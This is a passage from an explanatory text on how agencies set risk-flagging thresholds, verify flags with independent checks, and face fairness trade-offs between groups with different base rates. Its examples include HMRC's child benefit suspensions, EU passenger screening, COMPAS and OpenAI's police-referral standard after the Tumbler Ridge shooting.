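An agency can flag as many cases as its staff can review. This avoids flags that nobody has time to check, and the agency doesn't have to weigh the harm of wrongly flagging someone against the harm of missing a real case. But the threshold then depends on the staff budget. If the agency hires a second officer, it starts flagging people it would have left alone the week before, although nothing about them has changed. If claims double in a recession, someone whose file would have been flagged before may escape notice. And in a year when hardly anyone is cheating, the team will keep working down its list until it fills its quota.

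A capacity rule still implies a judgment about how bad a missed fraud is compared with a false flag. If the last person on the list has a 2% chance of being a target, the agency is acting as though a missed fraud were 49 times as bad. Whoever set the budget probably never considered that ratio. Capacity makes more sense as an upper limit. Staff would start with the highest probabilities and stop at the threshold based on the relative harm of the two errors, even if they had time left that week. If they ran out of time first, managers would know roughly how much another officer would be worth.

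A fixed PPV floor, such as the 20% that Pollanen recommends for detention decisions, limits the share of flags that can be wrong. But PPV is an average, so a group of accurate flags can lift it above the floor even when most flags are weak. Suppose that the 1,000 highest-scoring people among the 10,890 flagged in the example include 500 targets, and the other 9,890 include 400. The overall PPV is 8.3%, which would meet a floor of 8%, but each of those 9,890 people has only a 4% chance of being a target, too low even for a phone call under the cost rule. A floor also places no limit on misses, so an agency can meet it by flagging only its surest cases.

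Legal standards of proof are a third source of thresholds, and the most respectable one, because courts have argued about them in public for centuries. Federal judges put "more likely than not" at about 55% on average, in the same survey that gave about 75% for "clear and convincing" evidence. Pollanen puts proof beyond reasonable doubt above 95%. Like any other threshold, each of these can be converted back into a ratio of the harm from a false flag to the harm from a missed case.

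| Threshold | What it implies about the two mistakes |
|---:|---|
| 2% | A miss is 49 times as bad as a false flag |
| 4.8% | A miss is 20 times as bad |
| 20% | A miss is 4 times as bad |
| 50% | The two are equally bad |
| 75% | A false flag is 3 times as bad as a miss |
| 95% | A false flag is 19 times as bad |

"More likely than not" treats the two mistakes as equally bad. That suits a debt dispute between two companies better than a government agency's decision whether to stop a tenant's housing payment. Standards of proof are also meant for the end of a process, after both sides have spoken. If the benefits agency required a 50% probability before calling a tenant, it would need a likelihood ratio of 999, and the system in the example, with its ratio of 90, could never prompt a call. The law requires less evidence for smaller intrusions. Police need less to question somebody than to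 arrest them, and less to arrest them than a court needs to convict.

For jail, the legal and the economic approaches both support a high threshold. The legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson, whose work Pollanen cites, weighed the costs and benefits of detaining people before trial and concluded that the risk would have to be substantially higher than 50% to justify detention. Pollanen's 20% looks low by comparison, since it implies that a missed offender is four times as bad as a needless detention. He offers it only as a minimum, but at a base rate of 3%, a tool would still need a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach it, which is higher than he thinks current tools achieve.

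### Can liberty and money share a scale?

Choosing a threshold this way assumes that somebody can say how many missed frauds are as bad as one wrongly stopped payment, or how many violent crimes are as bad as a year of needless jail. A critic could object that liberty and money share no common scale, so any exchange rate between them would be made up. The harms also fall on different people. Denise goes without her rent money, without having been asked, so that taxpayers lose a little less to fraud.

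The standard answer is that any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody writes it down. If the agency in the example suspends payments to everyone it flags, it suspends eleven honest people for every fraudster. Switching the system off also implies a ratio, because the agency then accepts 900 undetected frauds to spare 9,990 honest people from suspension.

That answer is right that nobody can choose a threshold and stay neutral about the harm each kind of error does. But a ratio inferred from a threshold only describes what an agency does, and the threshold may have been just a supplier's default setting. The answer also doesn't address people who think some actions are wrong however large the benefit. Somebody who believes the state must never jail a person for a crime they haven't committed isn't making an arithmetic mistake. On that view, no probability is high enough, and the agency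 should rule the action out before it calculates thresholds for the rest.

The implied ratio is most useful as a check on officials. If a minister wouldn't defend "eleven honest people for each fraudster" in public, the threshold or the action is wrong. Developers can calculate how many true and false flags each threshold would produce, but neither they nor a fraud team with a savings target has any special authority to decide which mixture is acceptable. For public agencies, elected officials should make that choice and publish it, because they answer to claimants as well as taxpayers. It also helps to choose the threshold before seeing the results. Foo and Chang similarly recommend that hospital clinicians help set the threshold and the tolerance for uncertainty before anyone begins monitoring a model.

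### When the evidence is too thin to choose

With a single threshold, people with nearly the same score can be treated very differently. Denise scored 0.83 and lost her payment, while her neighbour scored 0.79 and heard nothing. The 0.04 gap may be too small to show that their risks differ.

An agency can instead put a "cannot tell" band around the threshold. For people inside the band, the system makes no recommendation and an officer finds out more. With the invented costs above, the band is very wide, because phoning is the best choice for anyone with a probability between 4.8% and 70%. A band is only useful if the officer can get more information, and if getting it costs less than the mistake it might prevent. If the officer has to decide on the spot, the best estimate is still the best guide, and "cannot tell" means doing nothing in practice.

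Uncertainty about the probability is another reason for a band. A model that has learned from only a few targets might estimate a risk at 6% when the true risk could be anywhere from 2% to 15%. Foo and Chang designed a test for this. They fit a risk model as records accumulate and, at sample sizes set in advance, calculate a range for the risk of each profile, a combination of characteristics such as low birth weight and a young mother. They certify the decision for a profile if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold, and otherwise leave it open.

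Checking many profiles many times produces flukes, so the method uses wider ranges than usual. In one simulation, 40 profiles had risks exactly on the threshold. Ordinary 95% ranges wrongly put at least one profile clearly above or below the threshold in 19% of runs after one look, and in 76% after twenty looks. With the wider ranges, this happened in about 0.5% of runs.

The most important part of Foo and Chang's method is the choice of which people to count. When targets are rare, almost everyone is obviously below the threshold, so a model can decide 99% of cases and still be uncertain about the few people who might be above it. Foo and Chang therefore compared two rules for declaring a model ready. The first allows up to 10% of all profiles to remain undecided. The second counts only the profiles that might still be above the threshold and allows up to 10% of those to remain undecided.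 Both rules also require the ranges to be narrow.

Foo and Chang applied the rules to 300,000 American births from 2013, including 1,660 babies who died, again with a threshold of 5%. They repeated this 1,000 times, shuffling the order of births within each month. Under the first rule, the model counted as ready in every run, after 141,345 births and about 808 deaths. By then, the decision was still open for 57% of the profiles that might have been above the threshold. Under the second rule, the model never counted as ready, and after all 300,000 births the decision was still open for 41% of those profiles. Foo and Chang also tried 26 other combinations of threshold and tolerance, and the model did not meet the second rule with any of them.

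The result of none out of 1,000 is less decisive than it sounds, because the runs reshuffle the same births and so amount to one result. The ranges are also deliberately cautious. They extend almost five standard errors each way instead of the usual two, and a less cautious method would have settled more cases. The requirement that ranges be no wider than one percentage point in nine cases out of ten is questionable too, since a baby whose risk is somewhere between 20% and 40% is plainly above a 5% threshold. The model would still have failed without that requirement, because it left 41% of decisions open, four times the share the rule allows.

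The model performed well by the usual measures, with an AUC of 0.85 on the later births and predicted risks that closely matched the actual death rates. A model can therefore pass a normal validation and still leave it unclear which side of the threshold many of the relevant people are on, because there are too few examples of the rare outcome. The information in the data grows with the number of deaths and hardly at all with the number of healthy babies, and Foo and Chang point out that inventing artificial cases to balance the data adds none. A benefits agency with ten million claims and 200 proven frauds has, for this purpose, a small dataset. Unlike the birth records, that dataset also lacks outcomes for most of the people the agency never investigated.

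A "cannot tell" band would be practical in the birth example. The open profiles made up only 0.8% of births, or about 32,000 a year in the United States, and a nurse could take a second look at each. The certified decisions also need some caution, because their reliability depends on the model's assumptions. In a simulation where risk followed a curve but the model assumed a straight line, every run that reached certification got at least one profile in 60 wrong.

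### When an AI company should call the police

In most of these examples a missed target costs money, but in other cases lives are at stake. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Global News reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had flagged and banned the shooter's account in June 2025 but didn't tell the police until after the attack.

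O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had examined it. The reviewers decided that it broke the rules on violence but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required before referring an account to police. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account.

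Accounts differ on how close the decision was. Employees debated whether to call the police before company leaders decided against it, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a McGill University memo that urges Canada to regulate chatbots. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert police. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). British Columbia has also sued the company, and its attorney general says that OpenAI refused to hand over the shooter's chats, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Without those chats, outsiders can't judge how likely an attack looked in June 2025.

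OpenAI has since loosened its standard, changing how reviewers apply it more than how it is worded. An earlier post, quoted by Al-Sibai in the online magazine Futurism, said the company might refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says the company notifies police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". More importantly, the user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to refer a case. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the banned account if it found it today.

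In her letter of 26 February, she also says the company revised the criteria "several months ago", apparently after the ban but before the shooting. In that case, the account would have qualified for referral if someone had reviewed old bans before the shooting. Canada's minister later said OpenAI would re-examine past cases under the new standard, but the company didn't confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

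The word "imminent" adds a test that the cost rule doesn't contain. A user with a 30% chance of killing someone within the next year poses a serious risk, but may not count as an imminent threat until the day they act. The Tumbler Ridge attack came more than seven months after the ban, so reviewers could have applied the old standard correctly and still missed it. Timing does matter when choosing a response. A distant threat leaves time to try something gentler than a police visit, such as involving a relative or a doctor.

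OpenAI also has milder options. ChatGPT already refuses some requests, and in October 2026 the company announced that it would give more cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Bans and police referrals come above these. This order makes sense under the cost rule, since an ended chat harms a crime novelist flagged by mistake less than a police visit would. But OpenAI has published no estimate of how likely violence must be before it takes any of these steps.

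The referral threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a murder than to send police to an innocent person's door, and on how often a referral would prevent the murder. If failing to stop a murder is 1,000 times as bad, and every referral of a genuine attacker would prevent the attack, the threshold is 0.1%. But a referral prevents a murder only if the police can find the person, take the report seriously and do something effective. If only one in twenty referrals of genuine attackers would prevent the attack, the ratio drops to 50 and the threshold rises to about 2%. All of these numbers are guesses, and a reasonable person could choose others that make the threshold ten times higher or lower.

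Even a 2% threshold is hard to reach, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, by O'Leary's count, and very few of them are would-be killers. If one user in a million is planning an attack, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 20,000. A chat that names a school, a gun and a date might well be that strong, but one full of rage and violent fantasies almost certainly isn't, because many harmless people write such things. So when OpenAI stopped requiring a target, a method and a time, it gave up some of the details that made its evidence strong enough. It will catch more attackers this way, but the share of its referrals that are right will probably fall.

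The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposes a lower standard in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He argues that it would expose users to police investigations "or worse" and push companies to monitor their customers more closely. The same duty, he adds, would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. He concedes that reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better in hindsight, but thinks the company should be judged on whether it followed a sound process. An expert quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* warned that rules made in response to a horrific crime may not prevent similar crimes.

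Judging this case in hindsight is a problem of selective labels. We know about the one banned user who went on to kill, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were five, failing to call the police was a dreadful mistake, but if there were 50,000, a standard low enough to catch the shooter would have sent police to tens of thousands of harmless people. A review of the old cases could supply that number, which is a good reason to do it even if it finds nobody dangerous.

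A referral can do serious harm. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cites the case as an example of referrals doing good, but the arrest alone can't show whether the referral saved a child's life or jailed a man for things he would never have done.

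OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The published total doesn't show whether about four of the referrals (2%) or about a hundred (half) concerned people who would have attacked someone.

OpenAI's incentives are a reason not to leave the choice of threshold to the company. Before Tumbler Ridge, it had angered users by admitting that it might report them to the police. Now it faces lawsuits over a user it didn't report. Neither pressure has much to do with how the harm of a wrongful police visit compares with the harm of missing a killer. Geist wants governments to make companies publish their referral standards and yearly referral totals, and to write uniform rules if the standards turn out to be too strict. Judging a threshold also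 requires knowing how many referrals were right and how many attackers the company had flagged but not reported. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing either of those numbers.

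## Checking a flag before acting on it

At OpenAI, human reviewers look at a flagged account before anyone calls the police. How much a step like this helps depends on where the reviewer's information comes from. It can turn a list of mostly innocent people into one of mostly targets, or it can add almost nothing.

### What a second check does to the odds

In the example of a million people, the system raises 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones, so its PPV is 8.3%. Suppose officers put all 10,890 flagged people through a second check, which confirms 90% of targets and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent people. That leaves 810 true flags and about 500 false ones, and the PPV rises to 62%.

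This check is much weaker than the system. Its likelihood ratio is 18 (90% ÷ 5%), compared with the system's 90, and it would have wrongly flagged almost 50,000 people if the agency had used it to screen the whole million. It works well here because the system has already raised the odds from 1:999 to about 1:11. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of about 18:11, or a 62% chance that a person flagged by both is a target.

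Engineers call this arrangement a *tiered system*. Cazares recommends it to managers whose detectors raise too many false alarms, because operators may start to respond slowly, ignore the alarms or switch the machine off. In her invented example, a cheap scanner screens 10,100 items of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. It flags 90 of those and 500 harmless items, so 15% of its alarms are right. A more expensive scanner then examines only the 590 flagged items. It flags 88 of the 90 that contain explosives and 25 harmless ones, so 78% of its alarms are right. Both scanners wrongly flag 5% of the harmless items they examine. The second scanner's alarms are right more often mainly because 15% of the items it examines contain explosives, compared with 1% for the first.

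Each check also misses some targets. Cazares's two scanners together find 88 of the 100 threats, two fewer than the first alone. In the benefits example, the second check clears 90 of the 900 fraudsters, so the agency now catches 81% of targets instead of 90%. A third check as good as the second would raise the PPV to 97% but reduce the share caught to 73%. Missing that many targets might be acceptable if it spares honest tenants, but few people would accept it when screening for bombs.

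A PPV of 62% is still too low to justify suspending a payment when the officer could phone instead. With the invented costs used earlier, that would require a PPV of 70%. So even after a good second check, the officer should usually phone.

### Why the check has to be independent

These calculations assume that the system and the second check make their mistakes independently. This means that an innocent person the system flags must be no more likely to fail the check than any other innocent person. The same must be true of flagged targets compared with other targets.

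Denise got her flag because her brother registered his car at her address. If an officer looks her up in an insurance database that copies its addresses from the vehicle register, he will find the same car at the same address and feel more certain, although he has learned nothing new. His colleague's note about the home visit is far better evidence, because counting the people in a flat doesn't depend on the register.

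Suppose the check in the main example reuses the system's faulty data and therefore confirms half of the false flags instead of 5%. That leaves 4,995 false flags and 810 true ones, so the PPV is only 14%. The agency has examined almost 11,000 people and let 90 more fraudsters go, and about six in every seven people still flagged are not fraudsters.

Even a small overlap in errors can lower the PPV substantially. If a tenth of the false flags come from an error that the check shares, and the check performs at its stated accuracy on the rest, about 1,450 false flags remain and the PPV is 36% instead of 62%.

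Before an agency relies on a check, it can test the check on people whom the system flagged but a thorough investigation later cleared. This can show whether the odd records that led the system to flag them wrongly also cause errors in the check. A test on ordinary members of the public could miss this problem, because most of them don't have such records.

### Human review of air passengers

Under the European Union's passenger name record (PNR) directive, airlines send booking details for people who fly into or out of the EU to a police unit in each member state. Software compares the details with lists of wanted people and objects, and sometimes with travel patterns that might suggest terrorism or serious crime. A person must then review each match before the unit passes it to other authorities.

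The German government gave parliament the country's figures for 2025, in the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026):

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers repeatedly | 176,893,553 |
| Cases from database matches | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 4,615 |
| Cases forwarded after human review | 100,406 |
| Measures taken after police found a wanted person | 12,819 |
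| Measures based on arrest notices (included above) | 1,556 |

Reviewers forwarded about four in ten cases. Many alerts are issued for purposes other than arrest, so the 1,556 measures based on arrest notices, out of the 247,000 or so cases, don't show that more than 99% of flags were wrong. The other measures included 5,408 open checks, 2,848 attempts to establish where somebody lives or is staying, and 2,549 cases of observation or discreet checks.

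Even the total of 12,819 isn't enough to calculate a PPV. Another 76,204 forwarded alerts concerned objects, which can include stolen passports, and the government has not analysed what came of them. The members of parliament who asked for the figures also pointed out that some people book a flight and never board it. There may therefore be nobody at the gate even when a match is correct.

The most serious gap is that the government didn't say how many of the 4,615 pattern cases its reviewers forwarded, or whether any of those passengers turned out to be criminals. False flags are likely to be much more common with patterns than with a wanted list, because a passport can often settle whether a passenger is the person on the list, while a pattern match is a guess about someone the police may never have heard of.

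In 2022 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on this kind of screening in case C-817/19. European Commission figures showed that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the software's match for at least five in six of the people it flagged. The judges accepted that so many false matches limited the system's suitability. They allowed it to continue, with restrictions, because it had identified some dangerous passengers and because people checked the results. They wrote that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of that check.

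The court therefore set conditions for the check. Reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and they must keep records and look for discrimination. They may forward a match only if it gives grounds for reasonable suspicion. If a reviewer disagrees with the software, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The patterns must also take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt.

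The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer can't check the match properly and the passenger can't challenge it effectively. It is debatable whether the ban covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze, which doesn't rewrite its own criteria but may be just as hard to understand.

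Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the court never addressed the base rate, although the issue came up at the hearing. The court didn't say how many false matches would be too many, and Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials who face thousands of them can review each one meaningfully. Korff also concludes in *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?* (2024) that the court failed to deal with problems of evidence.

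The objection is much stronger for patterns than for wanted lists. If one flag in six is right, an independent check with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises the PPV to 78%, and a court could reasonably rely on it. But if one flag in a thousand is right, as could easily happen when software looks for unknown terrorists, the same check raises the PPV to only 1.8%. The Commission's figure of five in six combines lists and patterns, so we can't tell from it how often patterns alone are wrong. It is also based on the reviewers' own decisions, so we can't tell whether they were right about the people they didn't reject. And a reviewer who has only the booking data that the software used will struggle to make an independent check.

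One part of the judgment could raise the base rate by limiting who is screened. According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states may screen every flight within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, they may screen only selected routes, travel patterns or airports where there are indications that justify it. Leaving out low-risk flights increases the share of targets among the remaining passengers. By the end of 2025, however, Germany was processing data on every route into the country from elsewhere in the EU. The government says it selects such flights by risk assessment.

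### How HMRC dropped a check on child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, the parents must live in the UK. But after the first claim, HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so payments to people who have moved abroad can continue for years. In 2021 HMRC began discussing how to use Home Office travel data to find them, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

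The Home Office warned that the travel data couldn't establish where anyone lived. They show who intended to travel, so a family that cancels a holiday at the last minute can look as if it left. HMRC's scheme also used only flight records at first, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned. So could someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through the Republic of Ireland, across the land border.

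For a pilot in 2024, HMRC therefore added a second check against payroll tax records, which come from employers and so aren't affected by gaps in the flight data. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who appeared to have spent more than 12 weeks abroad. HMRC removed 79 for other reasons, such as a claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked the rest against the payroll records and dropped 527 who still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit investigations.

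At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of each enquiry. HMRC had planned to use experienced investigators, but they weren't available in time, and the check required judgment that temporary staff didn't have. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the change. The Home Office data also covered five years of possible absences instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

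Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, each time stopping the family's payments before writing to them. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) received a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC hadn't tested the longer form and can't say how many people received it, but believes most did.

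Simon Pilbrow and his family flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day trip in 2023. HMRC told him it had no record of his return and had stopped his child benefit, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but couldn't go because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter reached her two years later, The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports. If HMRC had kept to the pilot's 12 months of travel data, it would probably not have flagged either family.

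HMRC told the National Audit Office that it didn't use automated decision-making, because a member of staff decided each suspension. But without the payroll records, that person had little to go on except the travel data behind the flag, and reviewing the same data again isn't an independent check.

By mid-October, calls from claimants had risen sharply and HMRC realised it had to act. But in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, its highest weekly total. It stopped opening them at the end of the month.

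### What the missing check explains

By April 2026, HMRC had settled nearly all of the cases:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing check doesn't explain why confirmed ineligibility fell from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include people removed by payroll checks, whether before or after a suspension. HMRC says the rate fell because it later let families confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably did make confirming eligibility easier. The longer travel window may also have brought in more faulty records.

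HMRC could have spared 5,327 eligible families a suspension if it had made the simplified payroll check first instead of dropping it. It would still have suspended payments to 8,829 eligible families, and only about half of its suspensions would have been right. Payroll records are independent of flight records, but they don't cover the self-employed or parents without a job. In the pilot, the check removed only about a quarter of the eligible families from those flagged, which raised the PPV from 54% to 61%.

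HMRC's bigger mistake was to suspend payments before contacting anyone, which it had also done in the pilot. It took the 61% as support for immediate suspension, although the other 39% were 1,411 eligible families.

Suspending payments before checking also added little to the savings. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected for the year, though it still expects about £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for each £1 spent. The £60 million is roughly £6,300 for each of the 9,500 or so claims that HMRC estimated were ineligible. A month of child benefit at 2026 rates is about £117 for one child and £195 for two, so waiting a month for a reply would have reduced the savings by only 2% or 3%.

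HMRC began correcting the cases in late October. Newly trained staff ran a simpler payroll check on those still open, and by mid-November HMRC had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It also apologised, gave families four more weeks to send evidence and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, 51 claimants had received a total of £3,200. HMRC had settled 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, which left about a thousand families still waiting. It couldn't tell the auditors how long a family typically went without payments.

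### How many families wrongly lost their payments

Published counts range from 3,600 to 23,000, mostly because they use different dates and definitions. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* gives the lowest and earliest count, reporting that HMRC had restored more than 3,600 payments by mid-November 2025. pie.tax's *Majority of Parents Hit by Child Benefit Fraud Checks Found Eligible* reports that a minister later told Parliament 14,994 of the suspended claims had proved legitimate by 30 November.

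Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave the figure as 17,000 in January 2026. This counts restored payments, and HMRC can restore a payment without finally deciding that the family is eligible. The National Audit Office figures for April give 14,156, the sum of the families confirmed as eligible and those removed by the payroll check. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* has a similar number, around 13,700. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) has the highest count. It describes all 23,000 families as wrongly stripped of their benefits, which includes the 9,010 whom HMRC found ineligible.

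The share of flagged families judged ineligible rose from 4.3% in an early count, reported in The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, to 38% by April. Eligible families have good reason to reply quickly, while HMRC has to wait before it can close the case of someone who doesn't answer. By the end of December it had finished only 10% of the cases that it eventually judged ineligible. A system's first few months of results will therefore tend to overstate the share of flags that were wrong.

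The April totals aren't exact either. Some people who confirmed their eligibility by phone may live abroad. On the other hand, HMRC ends payments to people who never reply, and in January it assumed that 5,600 such families had left the country. Some of them may have moved house or given up on the form. By April, HMRC had also reopened 507 cases at the request of claimants it had first judged ineligible. The best estimate is that about 14,000 suspensions, or three in five, were wrongful.

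### Check, contact, then act

HMRC reordered the steps when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks payroll and other internal records first, and drops cases where the child was born after the supposed absence. It also leaves out claimants from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic of Ireland. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data. HMRC then writes to the remaining families, asks for two pieces of evidence instead of four, and gives them at least a month to reply. It suspends payments only if they don't reply, and waits another month before deciding whether to end the claim. It started with 50 new enquiries a week, while a separate team checked how staff handled every case, and raised the number to 100 in late April.

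Most agencies would do well to follow this order. Checking existing records comes first because it requires nothing from the flagged person, and thousands of the families need never have heard from HMRC. Contact comes next because people often know things that aren't in any database, such as why a holiday fell through or whose car is outside. Their answers also give the officer evidence independent of the original data. Silence is weaker evidence because letters go astray, so an officer should try a phone call or a text before treating it as an answer.

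Some dangers leave no time to check a flag first. If a scanner flags a suitcase, airport staff should keep it off the plane before they look for the owner, and a credible report that a child is in immediate danger calls for a visit the same day. Police may also have good reason not to warn a suspect who could destroy evidence. Whether to check first should depend on how much harm the delay would do. For most of HMRC's cases, a month's delay risked at most a couple of hundred pounds. An officer who has to act first should take the mildest action that removes the danger, and the check should follow within hours.

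## When groups have different base rates

A second check can reduce the number of wrong flags and still leave one group with far more of them than another. Whether that is unfair depends on what equal treatment means. It could mean that innocent people in every group have the same chance of being flagged (equal false positive rates), or that a flag is right equally often in every group (equal PPV). It could also mean that the system finds the same share of targets in each group (equal sensitivity), or that it flags the same share of each group (*statistical parity*). When groups have different base rates, no realistic system can meet all four standards at once.

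COMPAS made this conflict famous. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017) showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. A tool with equally reliable labels was bound to have unequal error rates here, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

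### Why the standards conflict

The proof only requires counting. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. It contains N × p targets, and the system flags N × p × sensitivity of them. For every true flag, it also raises (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. With a PPV of 25%, for example, that is three false flags for each true one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the group's N × (1 − p) non-targets gives Chouldechova's identity:

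false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, only the first bracket differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose each group has 10,000 people and, in both groups, the system finds 60% of targets and half the people it flags are targets.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 2% | 4% |
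| Targets | 200 | 400 |
| True flags | 120 | 240 |
| False flags | 120 | 240 |
| Non-targets | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| False positive rate | 1.2% | 2.5% |

An innocent person in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group A. The agency cannot close this gap without creating another. If it found a way to cut group B's false positive rate to 1.2% and still catch 60% of targets, 67% of its flags would be correct in group B but only 50% in group A. If it instead kept the PPV at 50% in both groups while making the same cut, it would find only 29% of the targets in group B instead of 60%.

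The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the system never flags an innocent person. A very accurate system comes close to meeting the second condition. If 99.5% of flags were right, as with London's face-matching cameras, the false positive rates in the example would be 0.006% and 0.013%. Group B's rate would still be twice as high, but the system would wrongly flag only one in 8,000 innocent people in that group.

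Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about scores, which holds before anyone sets a threshold. They required that a score of 0.3 mean a 30% chance in every group, that targets have the same average score in every group, and that non-targets do too. If scores match real probabilities, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If a is the average score of targets and b is that of non-targets, then p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to p ÷ (1 − p) = b ÷ (1 − a). If a and b are the same in two groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect and every target scores 1 and every non-target scores 0.

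### Real differences and recorded ones

These formulas use whatever base rates are in the records, and the records may be wrong. Suppose 4% of claimants commit fraud in each of two towns, but investigators catch 80% of the fraudsters in one town and 40% in the other. The records will show base rates of 3.2% and 1.6%. A model trained on them will give higher scores to people in the first town, and a test against the same records will appear to confirm those scores. Equally thorough checks on random claimants in both towns would expose the mistake.

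Some differences in base rates are real. People with irregular earnings, for example, have more chances to misreport their income than people on a fixed salary. But a real difference doesn't settle what is fair to the honest people in the group, who have done nothing to deserve more suspicion.

Unequal recording can also weaken a system even when the true base rates are the same. Pollanen calls this the *surveillance ceiling*. Many risk tools in American courts count markers such as earlier arrests and missed court dates. If police stop people in one neighbourhood more often, its peaceful residents collect more markers, so more of them will look like violent offenders.

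His model has two groups, and 3% of each are targets. A tool checks ten yes-or-no markers and flags anyone who has enough of them. In both groups, a target has a 68% chance of having any given marker. A non-target has a 15% chance in the lightly policed group and a 35% chance in the heavily policed one. The markers are moderately correlated.

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---:|---:|
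| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |

With the same threshold, the tool is right about most of the people it flags in one group and wrong about eight in nine of those it flags in the other. Pollanen also proves that the ratio between the false positive rates grows exponentially with the number of markers the tool counts, if it always requires the same proportion of them, at least when the markers are independent.

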